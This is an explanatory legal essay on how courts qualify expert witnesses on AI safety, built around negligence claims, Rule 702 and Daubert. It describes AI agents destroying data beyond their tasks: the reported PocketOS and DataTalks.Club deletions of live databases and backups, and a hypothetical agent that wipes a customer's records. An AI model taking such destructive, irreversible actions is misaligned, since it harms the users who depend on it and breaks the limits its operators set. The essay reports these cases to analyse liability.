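# Qualifying Expert Witnesses on AI Safety When the Field Has No Credentials or Licences

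## What an expert witness is, and why AI safety has no licence to check

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions because of their specialised knowledge. Ordinary witnesses must mostly keep to what they saw, heard or did, and leave the conclusions to the judge or jury. Before anyone may testify as an expert, the court must find that they know enough about the matter in question. Lawyers call this finding qualification. US federal courts make it under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and English civil courts make it under the common law and Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules.

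A court can start by checking the licence of a surgeon or a structural engineer, but AI safety has no licence to check. The field works on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or goals their developers did not intend. People enter it from computer science departments, AI companies and philosophy faculties, or through their own reading. Nobody keeps a register of them, and anyone may use the title "AI safety researcher". US courts have begun to hear injury claims over AI models, and some of those claims will depend on what a careful developer would have done, which a judge cannot determine without expert help.

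### What an expert may say that others may not

Ordinary witnesses may give some opinions. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 701*, allows an opinion if it rests rationally on the witness's own perception and helps the court. A passer-by may say that a car was going fast, but may not offer an opinion that draws on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The rule-makers added that restriction in 2000 because, according to the committee note in Justia's *Rule 701*, lawyers could otherwise avoid the reliability requirements of Rule 702 by presenting "an expert in lay witness clothing".

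The same witness can give both ordinary and expert evidence. An engineer at an AI company may tell the court, as an ordinary witness, that she ran the release tests in March and left one out. If counsel then asks whether a careful company would have left it out, she has to qualify as an expert before answering, because her answer draws on technical knowledge.

The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual for US judges, says that a judge need not examine an expert's qualifications unless the other side objects. If it does, the side offering the witness must show that the witness is more likely than not qualified. The chapter also notes that some US appeal courts tell trial judges to avoid the word "expert" in front of a jury, because it lends the witness the court's authority. That worry seems stronger in a field without credentials, where a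 judge's acceptance may be the closest thing to a credential that the jury hears about.

### Why a negligence claim needs experts

A person harmed by an AI system will often sue the developer in negligence, unless a contract already settles who bears the loss. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that defendants are liable for negligence in English law if they owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard of care, and so caused foreseeable harm. That standard is what a reasonably careful person or company would have done in the defendant's position. US law has much the same structure. According to an article in Lawfare, frontier AI developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

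*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives guidance on how such a claim would proceed in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but English judges will probably read it because they have decided few AI cases.

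Expert evidence is relevant at every contested point in the analysis after duty. On the standard of care, Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the drafters regard industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick". On foreseeability, lawyers at Mishcon de Reya, writing about the draft version in *AI and liability does English law need to change*, expected that courts would need expert evidence to decide whether a developer could have anticipated its tool's behaviour. Experts have their most active role in causation. Mandagere explains that where nobody kept adequate records, an expert may be able to fill the gap by experimenting on the system.

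According to the account in Noema, American plaintiffs face a harder version of the same task. A developer is liable only if it failed to adopt a precaution that was well established, and the plaintiff's experts have to show both that the precaution was well established and that it would have prevented the injury.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should let some claims go to a jury with no further evidence of carelessness, where a model's behaviour closely resembles a deliberate wrong or plainly defeats legitimate expectations of safe performance. A plaintiff with a serious enough malfunction could then get to trial without an expert on the standard of care, though the developer would presumably still call one. This would require a change in the law, so for now a plaintiff should still expect to need one.

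### The case of the deleted records

Suppose a company develops an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and sells it to businesses. A customer asks the agent to clean up duplicate entries in its records. The agent deletes the records, then the backups. The customer sues, saying that the developer skipped a test that careful developers run before release. In this test, developers put the agent in a dummy copy of a business system where destructive commands are available and see whether it uses them. The developer replies that the test was not standard practice and would have missed this fault anyway. Suppose also that the contract does not bar the claim and that the court accepts a duty of care. Neither is certain in practice, particularly where the loss is purely financial.

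The facts are plausible. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records how a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and wiped a rental-management platform's live data, causing a 30-hour outage. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another incident, in which an agent deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created. The hosting company restored the data within 24 hours.

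Three questions in the imagined case need experts:

- (a) What made the model do it?
- (b) What did careful developers do at the time?
- (c) How likely did such harm look beforehand?

Question (a) is about causation. The fault might lie in the model's training, the customer's instruction, the agent's permissions, or the software around the model, which another company may have written (PocketOS was using Anthropic's model through a tool called Cursor). A witness could rebuild the customer's system, run the agent in it many times, and change one condition at a time. Since the same model can behave differently on identical instructions, the result will probably be a failure rate rather than a yes or no. The witness also needs access to the model, ideally the version that did the damage. Besides explaining the deletion, the customer has to show that the missing test would have caught the problem.

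Question (b) concerns the standard of care, and a few companies hold much of the information needed to answer it. Developers publish some of their testing practice, but a professor who has read every published safety report may still not know which tests engineers drop when a launch date slips. Common practice also does not settle what care was required. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case of 1932, the court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios even though most of the trade did the same. The expert on (b) may therefore have to say both what developers did and what they should have done, which require different kinds of knowledge.

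The answer to question (c), foreseeability, depends heavily on how the lawyers describe the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Legal Statement as finding a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Any developer releasing an agent after the PocketOS report could foresee that it might delete data. Yet Mandagere notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the *manner* of failure difficult to predict, and the exact misreadings that led from "remove duplicates" to an empty archive may well have been. One side's expert will discuss the kind of accident, and the other's will discuss the manner in which it happened. The court needs witnesses who can estimate the probability of either without relying on hindsight.

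### The check that medicine has

A judge can assess a proposed expert more easily in a case about a botched operation than in one about AI safety. In Britain the General Medical Council keeps a public register of doctors, with a separate list of specialists, and the law reserves certain medical titles for people on the register. In the United States state boards license doctors and specialty boards certify them. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a proposed witness is licensed, what their specialty is, and whether the regulator has ever disciplined them.

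None of this proves that the doctor is right, or even knows about the operation in dispute. It is a first check. Some rules require a licence to testify, but in most courts it just saves time.

A profession also helps courts set the standard of care. English courts judge a doctor against what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that this test still applies when the doctor uses AI. The AI's developer has no comparable body. The court in the deleted-records case has neither a list of people to ask nor an organised profession whose usual practice they could describe.

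Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, drew the same contrast at a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026. Logan said that society requires doctors to train for years and be regulated, but called the assurance of AI systems an "emerging profession" whose career routes are still developing (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

### What a court could look at instead

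A degree in computer science, the obvious substitute for a licence, shows that the holder understands software and probably some machine learning. It does not necessarily show that they know how companies test agents before release, and a degree from 2010 predates the models in question. Even for the related job of checking AI systems, the required skills have not been settled. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists machine learning, law, governance and standards among the things that staff will likely need, but says the right combination is unclear.

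An attempt to license software engineers in the United States drew few candidates. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers, recounts that the society developed an exam with the Texas licensing board and two bodies from IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute. NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering exams, first offered it in 2013. When the council announced in 2018 that it would end the exam, it counted 81 candidates over five sittings, and only 19 people had registered for that April's sitting. The last sitting was in April 2019.

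The low demand may have had little to do with the ability of the people who did not take the examination. IEEE-USA pointed out that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination for which many competent software engineers had no background. Software engineers who do have that background can still take the computer engineering examination. But the software examination no longer exists, and a court that counted the lack of a licence against a software witness would be faulting them for not having passed it.

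Certificates, by contrast, are in demand. The accountancy body ACCA reported that more than 3,500 professionals had registered for a Certificate in Ethical Artificial Intelligence from the Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment, with BCS offering a parallel course on the technical side. Such a certificate may show that someone has studied the principles, but it would do little to help a witness with question (a). The UK government found that the quality of certificates of competence in AI assurance was generally hard to judge, and that no issuer had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service.

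The same roadmap, from September 2025, begins the most serious attempt to build something better. AI assurance means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and ministers want it to become a profession. They considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use and accrediting the firms themselves, but judged the market too immature for either. One reason, which matters for question (b), was that certifying a process could suggest a consensus on best practice "where it does not exist". They preferred to start with individuals, but thought that setting up a regulated body immediately "may be premature".

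In June 2026, they set up a consortium under BCS with an initial term of one year. The BCS page *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks, including a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and a process for registration. It describes a professional register only as "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. When the consortium launched, the trade association techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the sector had "no professional body to set and uphold standards". In a BCS survey that the Engineering Council reported, 82% of respondents thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be professionally registered.

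A register would help a court somewhat. The roadmap distinguishes certification, which follows a course of training, from registration, which assesses a person's existing skills and experience and so could admit people who learned on the job. But assurance only partly overlaps with AI safety. A competent auditor of a bank's lending model may not know why an AI agent would delete a backup, and a researcher who studies that question may see no reason to join a register of auditors. Even if the consortium delivers everything on time, the best witness on question (a) in a 2027 case could be missing from the register.

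### Who is likely to testify

So the court in the deleted-records case has to judge each proposed expert individually, and four kinds are likely to come forward. The machine-learning academic has a doctorate, a university post and publications on how models learn and fail, but may never have released a product. The laboratory safety researcher tests models for a company that builds them, often the defendant or one of its rivals, and knows what happens before a launch. The philosopher has thought carefully about risk, responsibility and what it means for a machine to pursue a goal, but has usually not trained a model. The self-taught researcher learned the subject by running experiments and publishing them online, and has no relevant degree.

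## How US courts decide who is an expert: Rule 702 step by step

Suppose the customer in the deleted-records case sues in a US federal court and calls a safety researcher to say that careful developers ran the missing test. The developer objects. The judge then turns to Rule 702, whose text and official notes appear in govinfo's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*, and checks five things:

- The witness is qualified.
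- The witness's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The customer has to show that each of these is more likely than not. The burden comes from Rule 104(a), under which the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. The customer does not have to show that the researcher is right, so a judge can find both sides' experts reliable and let them contradict each other at trial.

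Excluding the plaintiff's expert often ends the case. Defendants commonly ask the judge to exclude the expert and grant summary judgment (judgment without a trial), arguing that the plaintiff then has no evidence on an essential point.

### Qualification

A witness may qualify by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Any one of these is enough, and the rule does not require a degree or a licence. The original drafters were thinking of physicians, physicists and architects, but also of people they called "skilled" witnesses, such as bankers, or landowners testifying about land values.

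To decide whether a witness is qualified, courts usually compare the area in which the witness has superior knowledge with the subject of the testimony. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, described this approach in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026). The judges added that experts need not have run their own studies, since a review of other people's research can be enough. That should help a professor who has read the published work on AI agents but has never had access to a company's unreleased models.

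Courts differ on how closely an expert's experience must match the dispute. The National Academies describe a case in which a trial judge rejected an environmental expert because he had worked on hazardous waste at industrial sites, when the dispute was about sewage from an apartment complex. The appeal court disagreed because he had long experience with environmental contaminants, the subject on which the plaintiff had offered him as an expert, and did not need to have specialised in apartment buildings. On that reasoning, a researcher who has spent years testing chatbots for dangerous behaviour could probably qualify to testify about how agents are tested, though the developer's lawyers would still argue that chatbots can't take actions such as deleting backups.

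Being qualified satisfies only one of the five requirements. The plaintiffs in *Rutledge* claimed that acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children whose mothers took it while pregnant. The trial judge found every expert on both sides "eminently qualified". She then excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts as unreliable and gave judgment for the defendants in about 550 cases.

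### Help, and enough facts

The helpfulness requirement is usually easy to meet. The original committee note suggests asking whether an untrained person could decide the point just as well without the expert. Some courts required that testimony "appreciably help" the jury, a standard the rule-makers called unnecessarily strict in 2023. The testimony must also fit the dispute. For example, testimony about whether advanced AI might escape human control would not help a jury decide why a customer's backups disappeared.

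An expert may, however, teach general principles and leave the jury to apply them. The committee's examples include thermodynamics and blood clotting. In the deleted-records case, a machine-learning professor could explain how an agent turns a written instruction into commands, without giving an opinion on what went wrong. Such a witness must still be qualified and reliable, but has much less to defend, because they don't take the most contested step, which is applying general knowledge to this particular accident.

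A witness who does take that step needs enough facts. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos that his father had brought home on his work clothes. Neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had encountered at work, and the appeal court held that they had too little information to support their conclusion. An AI expert who had never seen the agent's logs or permissions would have the same problem. The customer's requests for the developer's internal records are therefore nearly as important as the choice of witness.

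Experts may rely on material that a court would not otherwise admit, such as second-hand reports, if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. Much of what AI safety researchers read is company reports and online posts, so the parties may well argue over what counts as reasonable reliance.

### Reliable methods: from Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American judges let scientists decide whether a method was sound. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeal court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Courts across the country adopted this test, which a judge could apply more or less by counting how many scientists in the field accepted a technique.

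Congress enacted Rule 702 in 1975 without mentioning general acceptance, and courts disagreed for years over whether the *Frye* test had survived. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical analysis and a reworking of earlier human studies, and the trial judge had excluded them because scientists did not generally accept those methods for proving causation. The justices unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. But they also made the trial judge a "gatekeeper", who must personally find that scientific testimony is reliable. They suggested five factors:

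1. whether the technique or theory can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential rate of error
4. whether standards exist to control how people use it
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeal court used all five and let in evidence from STRmix, a program that estimates whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Prosecutors wanted to use it to link a man to a gun. The court found that researchers had tested the program on mixtures made in a laboratory, that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had examined it, and that 99.1% of the time it correctly excluded people whose DNA was not in the sample. A national association of forensic laboratories had written standards for such software, and the FBI used STRmix.

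The missing test in the deleted-records case would do less well. Anyone with access to the model can repeat it, and enough repetitions give a failure rate for the agent. But the error rate that matters is how often the test passes an agent that later destroys real data, and there may be no figures on that. The test would be weaker still on standards and general acceptance, because the UK government found little agreement on good practice in AI assurance. These weaknesses would not automatically bar the testimony, because the factors are neither a complete list nor minimum requirements, and a judge may give more weight to some than to others.

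Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting from this part of *Daubert*, complained that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, the judges again rejected the plaintiffs' experts. The experts had done their research only for the litigation, and nobody had reviewed it. The court said their qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability were "not enough".

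So an AI researcher who published work on destructive agents before the lawsuit has an advantage over one who took up the subject after a lawyer contacted them. This helps mainly with general questions, such as whether agents of this kind misread clean-up instructions. Research on a particular accident can only begin after it happens, and the National Academies point out that courts do not expect experts to have done it earlier.

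### Reliable application, and the end of "because I say so"

An expert can use a sound method and still draw a conclusion that does not follow. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer, and four studies of people. Two of the four found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the last had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court saw "too great an analytical gap" between these data and the experts' opinion. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare say-so. Justice Stevens objected that the majority had judged the studies one at a time, when scientists often draw conclusions from a body of evidence in which no single study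 is decisive.

AI experts could easily leave the same gap. Published experiments in which other models deleted files do not show why this model deleted this customer's records. An expert can close the gap by finding a shared mechanism. In *Kennedy v. Collagen Corp.* (1998), no study showed that a cosmetic filler caused lupus, but good evidence showed that it made the body produce antibodies typical of lupus. The appeal court held that the expert's reasoning was sound enough for a jury to hear. The equivalent here might be reruns showing that the agent makes the same misreading as the models in the published experiments, under the same conditions.

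In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who are not scientists, so an AI engineer cannot avoid these questions by claiming to offer only practical know-how.

### What the 2000 and 2023 amendments changed

In 2000 the rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 by adding the requirements of sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application. They did not expect many exclusions, and wrote in their note that the rejection of expert testimony since *Daubert* had been "the exception rather than the rule".

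Many courts then applied the new requirements loosely. If an expert had thin data or had misapplied a method, judges often treated this as a question of weight and left it to the jury. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), a law professor and the rules committee's reporter since 1996, recounts how the committee responded. Capra partly blames *Daubert* itself, because there is "language in Daubert for everyone". Judges who wanted to admit more could quote its remark that cross-examination is the right way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence, while those who wanted to admit less could cite its footnote on the burden of proof.

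The committee had also started with a different concern, forensic experts who claimed more certainty than their methods allowed. A co-chair of a White House scientific review had raised it in a 2016 phone call to Capra. Capra drafted a separate rule for forensic witnesses and then an express ban on overstatement. The committee rejected the separate rule, partly because nobody could say exactly what "forensic" covered, and the Justice Department led the opposition to the ban.

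The amendment that took effect in December 2023 was a compromise. It put the burden of proof into the rule's text, so the side calling the expert must now show the court that each requirement is more likely than not met. It also reworded the last requirement. Previously the *expert* had to have applied the methods reliably, and now the expert's *opinion* must reflect a reliable application of them. Capra explains that this was meant to make judges check whether the opinion itself goes further than the method allows.

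The rule-makers maintained that they were only clarifying existing law. Some questions still go to weight. If an expert has a sufficient basis for her opinion, for example, her failure to consider one study is a matter for cross-examination. But the new wording could matter a good deal in AI cases. Suppose an expert runs the agent 100 times in a copy of the customer's system and it deletes the backups in 30 of them. She can report that rate, but she would have trouble justifying a claim that the developer's test would *certainly* have caught the fault. In *United States v. Valencia-Lopez*, a 2020 smuggling case, an appeal court held that a police expert should not have told the jury that the chance of a drug cartel using a coerced courier was "almost nil", because nobody had shown how his experience could support such certainty.

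### How strictly courts have applied the rule since

*Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (Christen, 2025) is the Ninth Circuit's leading decision on Rule 702. It binds the federal trial courts in California, including the one that ruled on the AI researcher Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*.

Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, Dr Andrew Schneider, was a board-certified oncologist with 34 years in practice. Schneider used the established technique of listing the possible causes of an illness and ruling them out one by one. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of uncertain origin described Engilis as "negative" for it. At a hearing before trial, Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33, and anything over 30 counts as obese. Schneider conceded that he could not say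 whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, relying on his own patients and an article he had found through Google the night before.

The trial judge excluded the opinion, which ended the case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Christen wrote that the side calling the expert must always prove every requirement and that there is no presumption in favour of admission, although some of the court's earlier decisions had described Rule 702 as favouring it. The court applied the pre-2023 text, because the trial judge had ruled two weeks before the amendment took effect, but said the result would be the same under either version.

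The problem was Schneider's failure to explain his reasoning, not his credentials. He had left most of that reasoning out of his written report, which under the federal rules of procedure must contain all of an expert's opinions and the reasons for them. The court accepted that clinical experience can support an opinion, especially on a rare disease with little literature, but said a "mere talismanic invocation" of that experience was not enough. AI safety is more like a rare disease than a common one, so its experts may get some latitude, but they will still have to address any existing research in writing.

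Other appeal courts have been strict too. In May 2025, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, voted eight to two in *EcoFactor v. Google* to order a new trial on damages (MacDonald, Sahlsten and Ott, 2025, *En Banc Court Scraps $20M Judgment Based on Inadmissible Expert Testimony*). The patent owner's expert had derived a royalty rate from three lump-sum settlements. According to Fed Circuit Blog, the court held that he lacked sufficient facts to claim that the industry accepted that rate, and it also faulted the trial judge for admitting his testimony without giving reasons.

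The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, ruled the other way six days after *Engilis*. Union Carbide, which lost, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its petition, as summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026), described a split: in the First and Fourth Circuits, challenges to an expert's factual basis always go to the weight of the testimony, while in five others the judge must first find that basis sufficient. The Chamber supported the company, and a party seeking review has an incentive to make a split look clean. But the disagreement is real, and it remains unresolved because the justices declined to hear the case in May 2026, as shown on the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026).

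Two months later the Second Circuit decided the appeal in *Rutledge* and restored three of the five excluded experts. The most important was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, who had analysed autism and ADHD together. The trial judge thought he should have analysed them separately. The appeals court replied that epidemiologists often combine related conditions, and that the Food and Drug Administration and Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had done so when looking at this drug. It said only that a jury could hear his approach, not that it was the best one. The other two experts remained excluded, one because he had not properly weighed the factors in his own method, and the other because he had not explained how he got from the studies to his claim that risk rises after 28 days of use.

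Lawyers disagree about how *Rutledge* affected the 2023 amendment. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court weakened the amendment by asking whether the experts' methods were generally accepted instead of whether the experts had applied them reliably. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* presents the decision as a middle ground and quotes a judge in another circuit who called the line between gatekeeper and decision-maker "unintelligible".

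The comparison in *Rutledge* is hard to apply to an AI safety witness. The court could compare Baccarelli with many other epidemiologists who had no stake in the lawsuit. But an AI expert may have only a handful of peers who have tested agents for this kind of fault, and several of them may work for the defendant.

### How appeal courts review the decision

Appeal courts decide afresh whether the trial judge used the right legal test, but they overturn the ruling itself only if the judge abused their discretion. *Joiner* established that the same standard applies whether the judge admitted or excluded the expert. The Second Circuit asks whether the ruling was "manifestly erroneous". Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI researcher, on the same report, and both rulings could survive an appeal.

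*Rutledge* and *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022) show that the deference has limits. In *Elosu*, the Ninth Circuit reversed a judge who had rejected a fire investigator's conclusions because eyewitnesses contradicted them. Weighing the expert against the eyewitnesses was the jury's job. Judges also err by refusing to decide. One held a full hearing on two scientists, said he did not "pretend to know enough" to exclude them, and let both testify before the jury. The appeal court called this an abdication. A judge who does not understand a dispute about neural networks must still rule on whether to admit the expert's testimony.

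### Options short of exclusion

Rule 702 applies to each opinion separately, so a judge can admit some of a witness's opinions and exclude others. The judge might let the safety researcher describe how developers test agents and report her own reruns, but bar her from saying that the developer put profit before safety. Judges can also make an expert state the limits of a technique. In *United States v. Hill* (2016), an appeals court approved evidence about a phone's location from an agent who had told the jury that he could not place the phone at an exact address.

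If the written filings leave doubts about an expert, the judge can question her before trial at a *Daubert* hearing, as happened to Dr Schneider. Some judges have instead ordered experts to submit a series of sworn statements explaining their reasoning. Neither step is compulsory. At a hearing, the judge may test whether the expert really did the work she describes, but the jury decides whether she is generally honest or biased towards one side. When there is no jury, some courts screen experts less strictly, reasoning that judges can discount weak evidence themselves.

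Under Rule 706, the court can also appoint its own expert. It may ask the parties for names or choose someone itself, but the person must agree to serve. The expert reports findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert under oath and call the expert at trial. In most civil cases the parties share the cost, and they can still call their own witnesses. Judges rarely use this power, but they have used it in technical disputes. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over the software in Android phones, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl to assess damages independently.

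A neutral expert would suit the deleted-records case, because the judge could give one person access to the developer's model under a confidentiality order. But a neutral expert might be hard to find, since many of the people who understand these systems have worked for a leading AI company, taken its grants or publicly criticised it. The appointment would also give one person great influence, because jurors may learn that the court chose the expert.

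### State courts, and why California matters most

Rule 702 applies in federal court, even to claims under state law. Engilis sued under Florida law, and the federal judges still applied the federal rule. State courts have their own rules of evidence, and many AI cases will stay in state court. A company sued in its home state usually cannot move the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives elsewhere, and several of the largest AI developers are based in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco in 2025.

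Section 720 of California's Evidence Code uses almost the same words as Rule 702. A witness qualifies through special knowledge, skill, experience, training or education sufficient for the subject. If the other side objects, the party calling the witness must show those qualifications before the witness gives an opinion. The witness's own testimony can be enough, so a researcher without a degree could qualify by describing her work on the stand.

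California judges also screen for reliability. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that the university had botched a clinical trial of its product. The company had made about $100,000 in profit in 1998. Its expert estimated lost profits of about $200 million to more than $1 billion by assuming that the company would have grown to resemble the world market leaders. The state's supreme court upheld the exclusion of that opinion. It held that trial judges must exclude opinions that are speculative, that rest on material experts could not reasonably use, or that the expert's own material does not support. The court borrowed *Joiner*'s language about the analytical gap, and it also warned judges not to choose between competing opinions. An AI expert who estimated what would have happened if the developer had run one more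 test would have to show that the estimate was not speculative.

For new scientific techniques, California adds a version of the *Frye* test, called the *Kelly* rule after a 1976 case. The side offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington also keep forms of *Frye*, while most other states now follow something closer to *Daubert*.

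General acceptance is a hard test for a young field to meet. If a researcher invents a way to read a model's internal workings and uses it to explain why the model deleted the backups, a *Frye* court may exclude the result until other scientists have adopted the technique, however well it works. But courts generally apply the test only to methods that are both new and scientific. Rebuilding a customer's system and running the software again is a familiar way to investigate a fault, so a lawyer in a *Frye* state would be wise to present it as ordinary engineering.

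## When experience can stand in for a degree in US courts

Experience alone can qualify an expert witness in a US federal court, since it is one of the five grounds listed in Rule 702. Showing that the witness's opinion is reliable is usually harder. A scientist can point to experiments, error rates and published papers, but a witness who learned by doing the work may have none of these and must show in some other way that the opinion is based on more than confidence.

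### The tyre examiner in *Kumho Tire*

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 the right rear tyre of Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out and the van overturned, killing one passenger and badly injuring others. The survivors sued the tyre's maker and distributor. They relied heavily on Dennis Carlson, a tyre-failure analyst with a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin.

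The tread had come away from the body of the tyre before the blowout. Carlson thought this usually had one of two causes: a defect, or an owner who had driven on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded. He looked for four signs of that kind of abuse:

- more tread wear on the tyre's shoulder than along its centre
- grooves where the tyre's inner edge had pressed too hard against the wheel
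- discoloured or deteriorating sidewalls
- marks at the rim flange, the lip of the wheel that holds the tyre in place

If he found fewer than two of these signs and no other, less common cause, he concluded that the tyre was defective. On this tyre he found some trace of all four signs, plus two badly repaired punctures. He judged them all insignificant and blamed a defect.

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed the ruling because it thought *Daubert* covered only science and considered Carlson's testimony to be based on experience. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice Breyer wrote that no clear line separates scientific from technical knowledge, and that judges could not apply a rule that depended on drawing one.

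The justices did not doubt Carlson's qualifications, and they accepted that a good examiner can often identify abuse by looking at a tyre and feeling it. But they doubted that Carlson could do it for this tyre. He claimed to draw conclusions from tiny differences in wear, yet could not tell from the tread whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his first opinion from photographs, and had not inspected the tyre itself until the morning of his deposition (sworn questioning before trial). In an earlier report, he had ruled out abuse based on the rim marks alone, without using his two-out-of-four rule. Although the industry tests tyres constantly, nobody produced another expert who used his rule or an article that supported it.

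The Supreme Court added that no one had argued that Carlson, if he still worked at Michelin, would have reported such a tyre to his employer as defective on these grounds. The remark illustrates the Court's standard that an expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that people in the field bring to their ordinary work. If an AI safety researcher would want 200 test runs before telling her own company why an agent failed, she should not give a jury an explanation after only five.

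Not every expert needs laboratory proof. The Court's example was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. A judge could still ask whether others in the trade would accept the way the tester had prepared. With an engineer, the judge might ask how often the method had given wrong answers. Few claims in AI safety are as easy to check as the perfume tester's skill, which anyone can test in an afternoon with a tray of unlabelled bottles.

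The Court also warned that agreement within a field proves nothing if the field is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. Opposing lawyers will probably quote that warning against anyone who forecasts AI catastrophes, since researchers can agree on a forecast long before anybody can test it. The warning is a much weaker objection to someone who describes how agents behaved in tests she ran.

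### What the rule-makers ask of an experienced witness

When the rule-makers amended Rule 702 in 2000, they revised their draft note to make clear that they did not mean to shut out witnesses who rely on experience. In some fields, according to the note on govinfo, experience is the main or only basis for a great deal of reliable testimony. But a witness who relies on it wholly or mainly must explain:

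1. how the experience leads to the conclusion
2. why the experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion
3. how the witness applied that experience reliably to the facts

The judge has to do more than take "the expert's word for it".

Suppose the customer in the deleted-records case calls a woman with no degree who used to manage the release of AI agents at two companies. She will testify on question (b), what careful developers did at the time. If she says only that in her experience careful developers ran the missing test, she hasn't explained how her experience supports that conclusion. She would do better to say that she worked on fourteen releases, that her teams ran the test before twelve of them, and that they postponed three releases because of the results.

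Showing that the experience is sufficient will be harder for her, because it covers only two companies rather than the industry. She might add that she hired engineers from other developers and learned their procedures, or that the developers' published reports describe the same test. She then has to connect this evidence to the defendant, for instance by showing that its agent had similar permissions and went on sale in the same period. The argument fails here if her fourteen releases were all chatbots that could not delete anything.

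An expert's "principles and methods" need not be scientific. The committee gives the example of a drug investigator who interprets code words in a recorded conversation. The principle is that dealers use code to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience to what they said. But the committee also told judges to examine witnesses who rely on experience as closely as they examine scientists. It said that the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely the judge should exclude the opinion, and an AI safety witness's inquiry could easily be both.

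### Witnesses whose experience was enough

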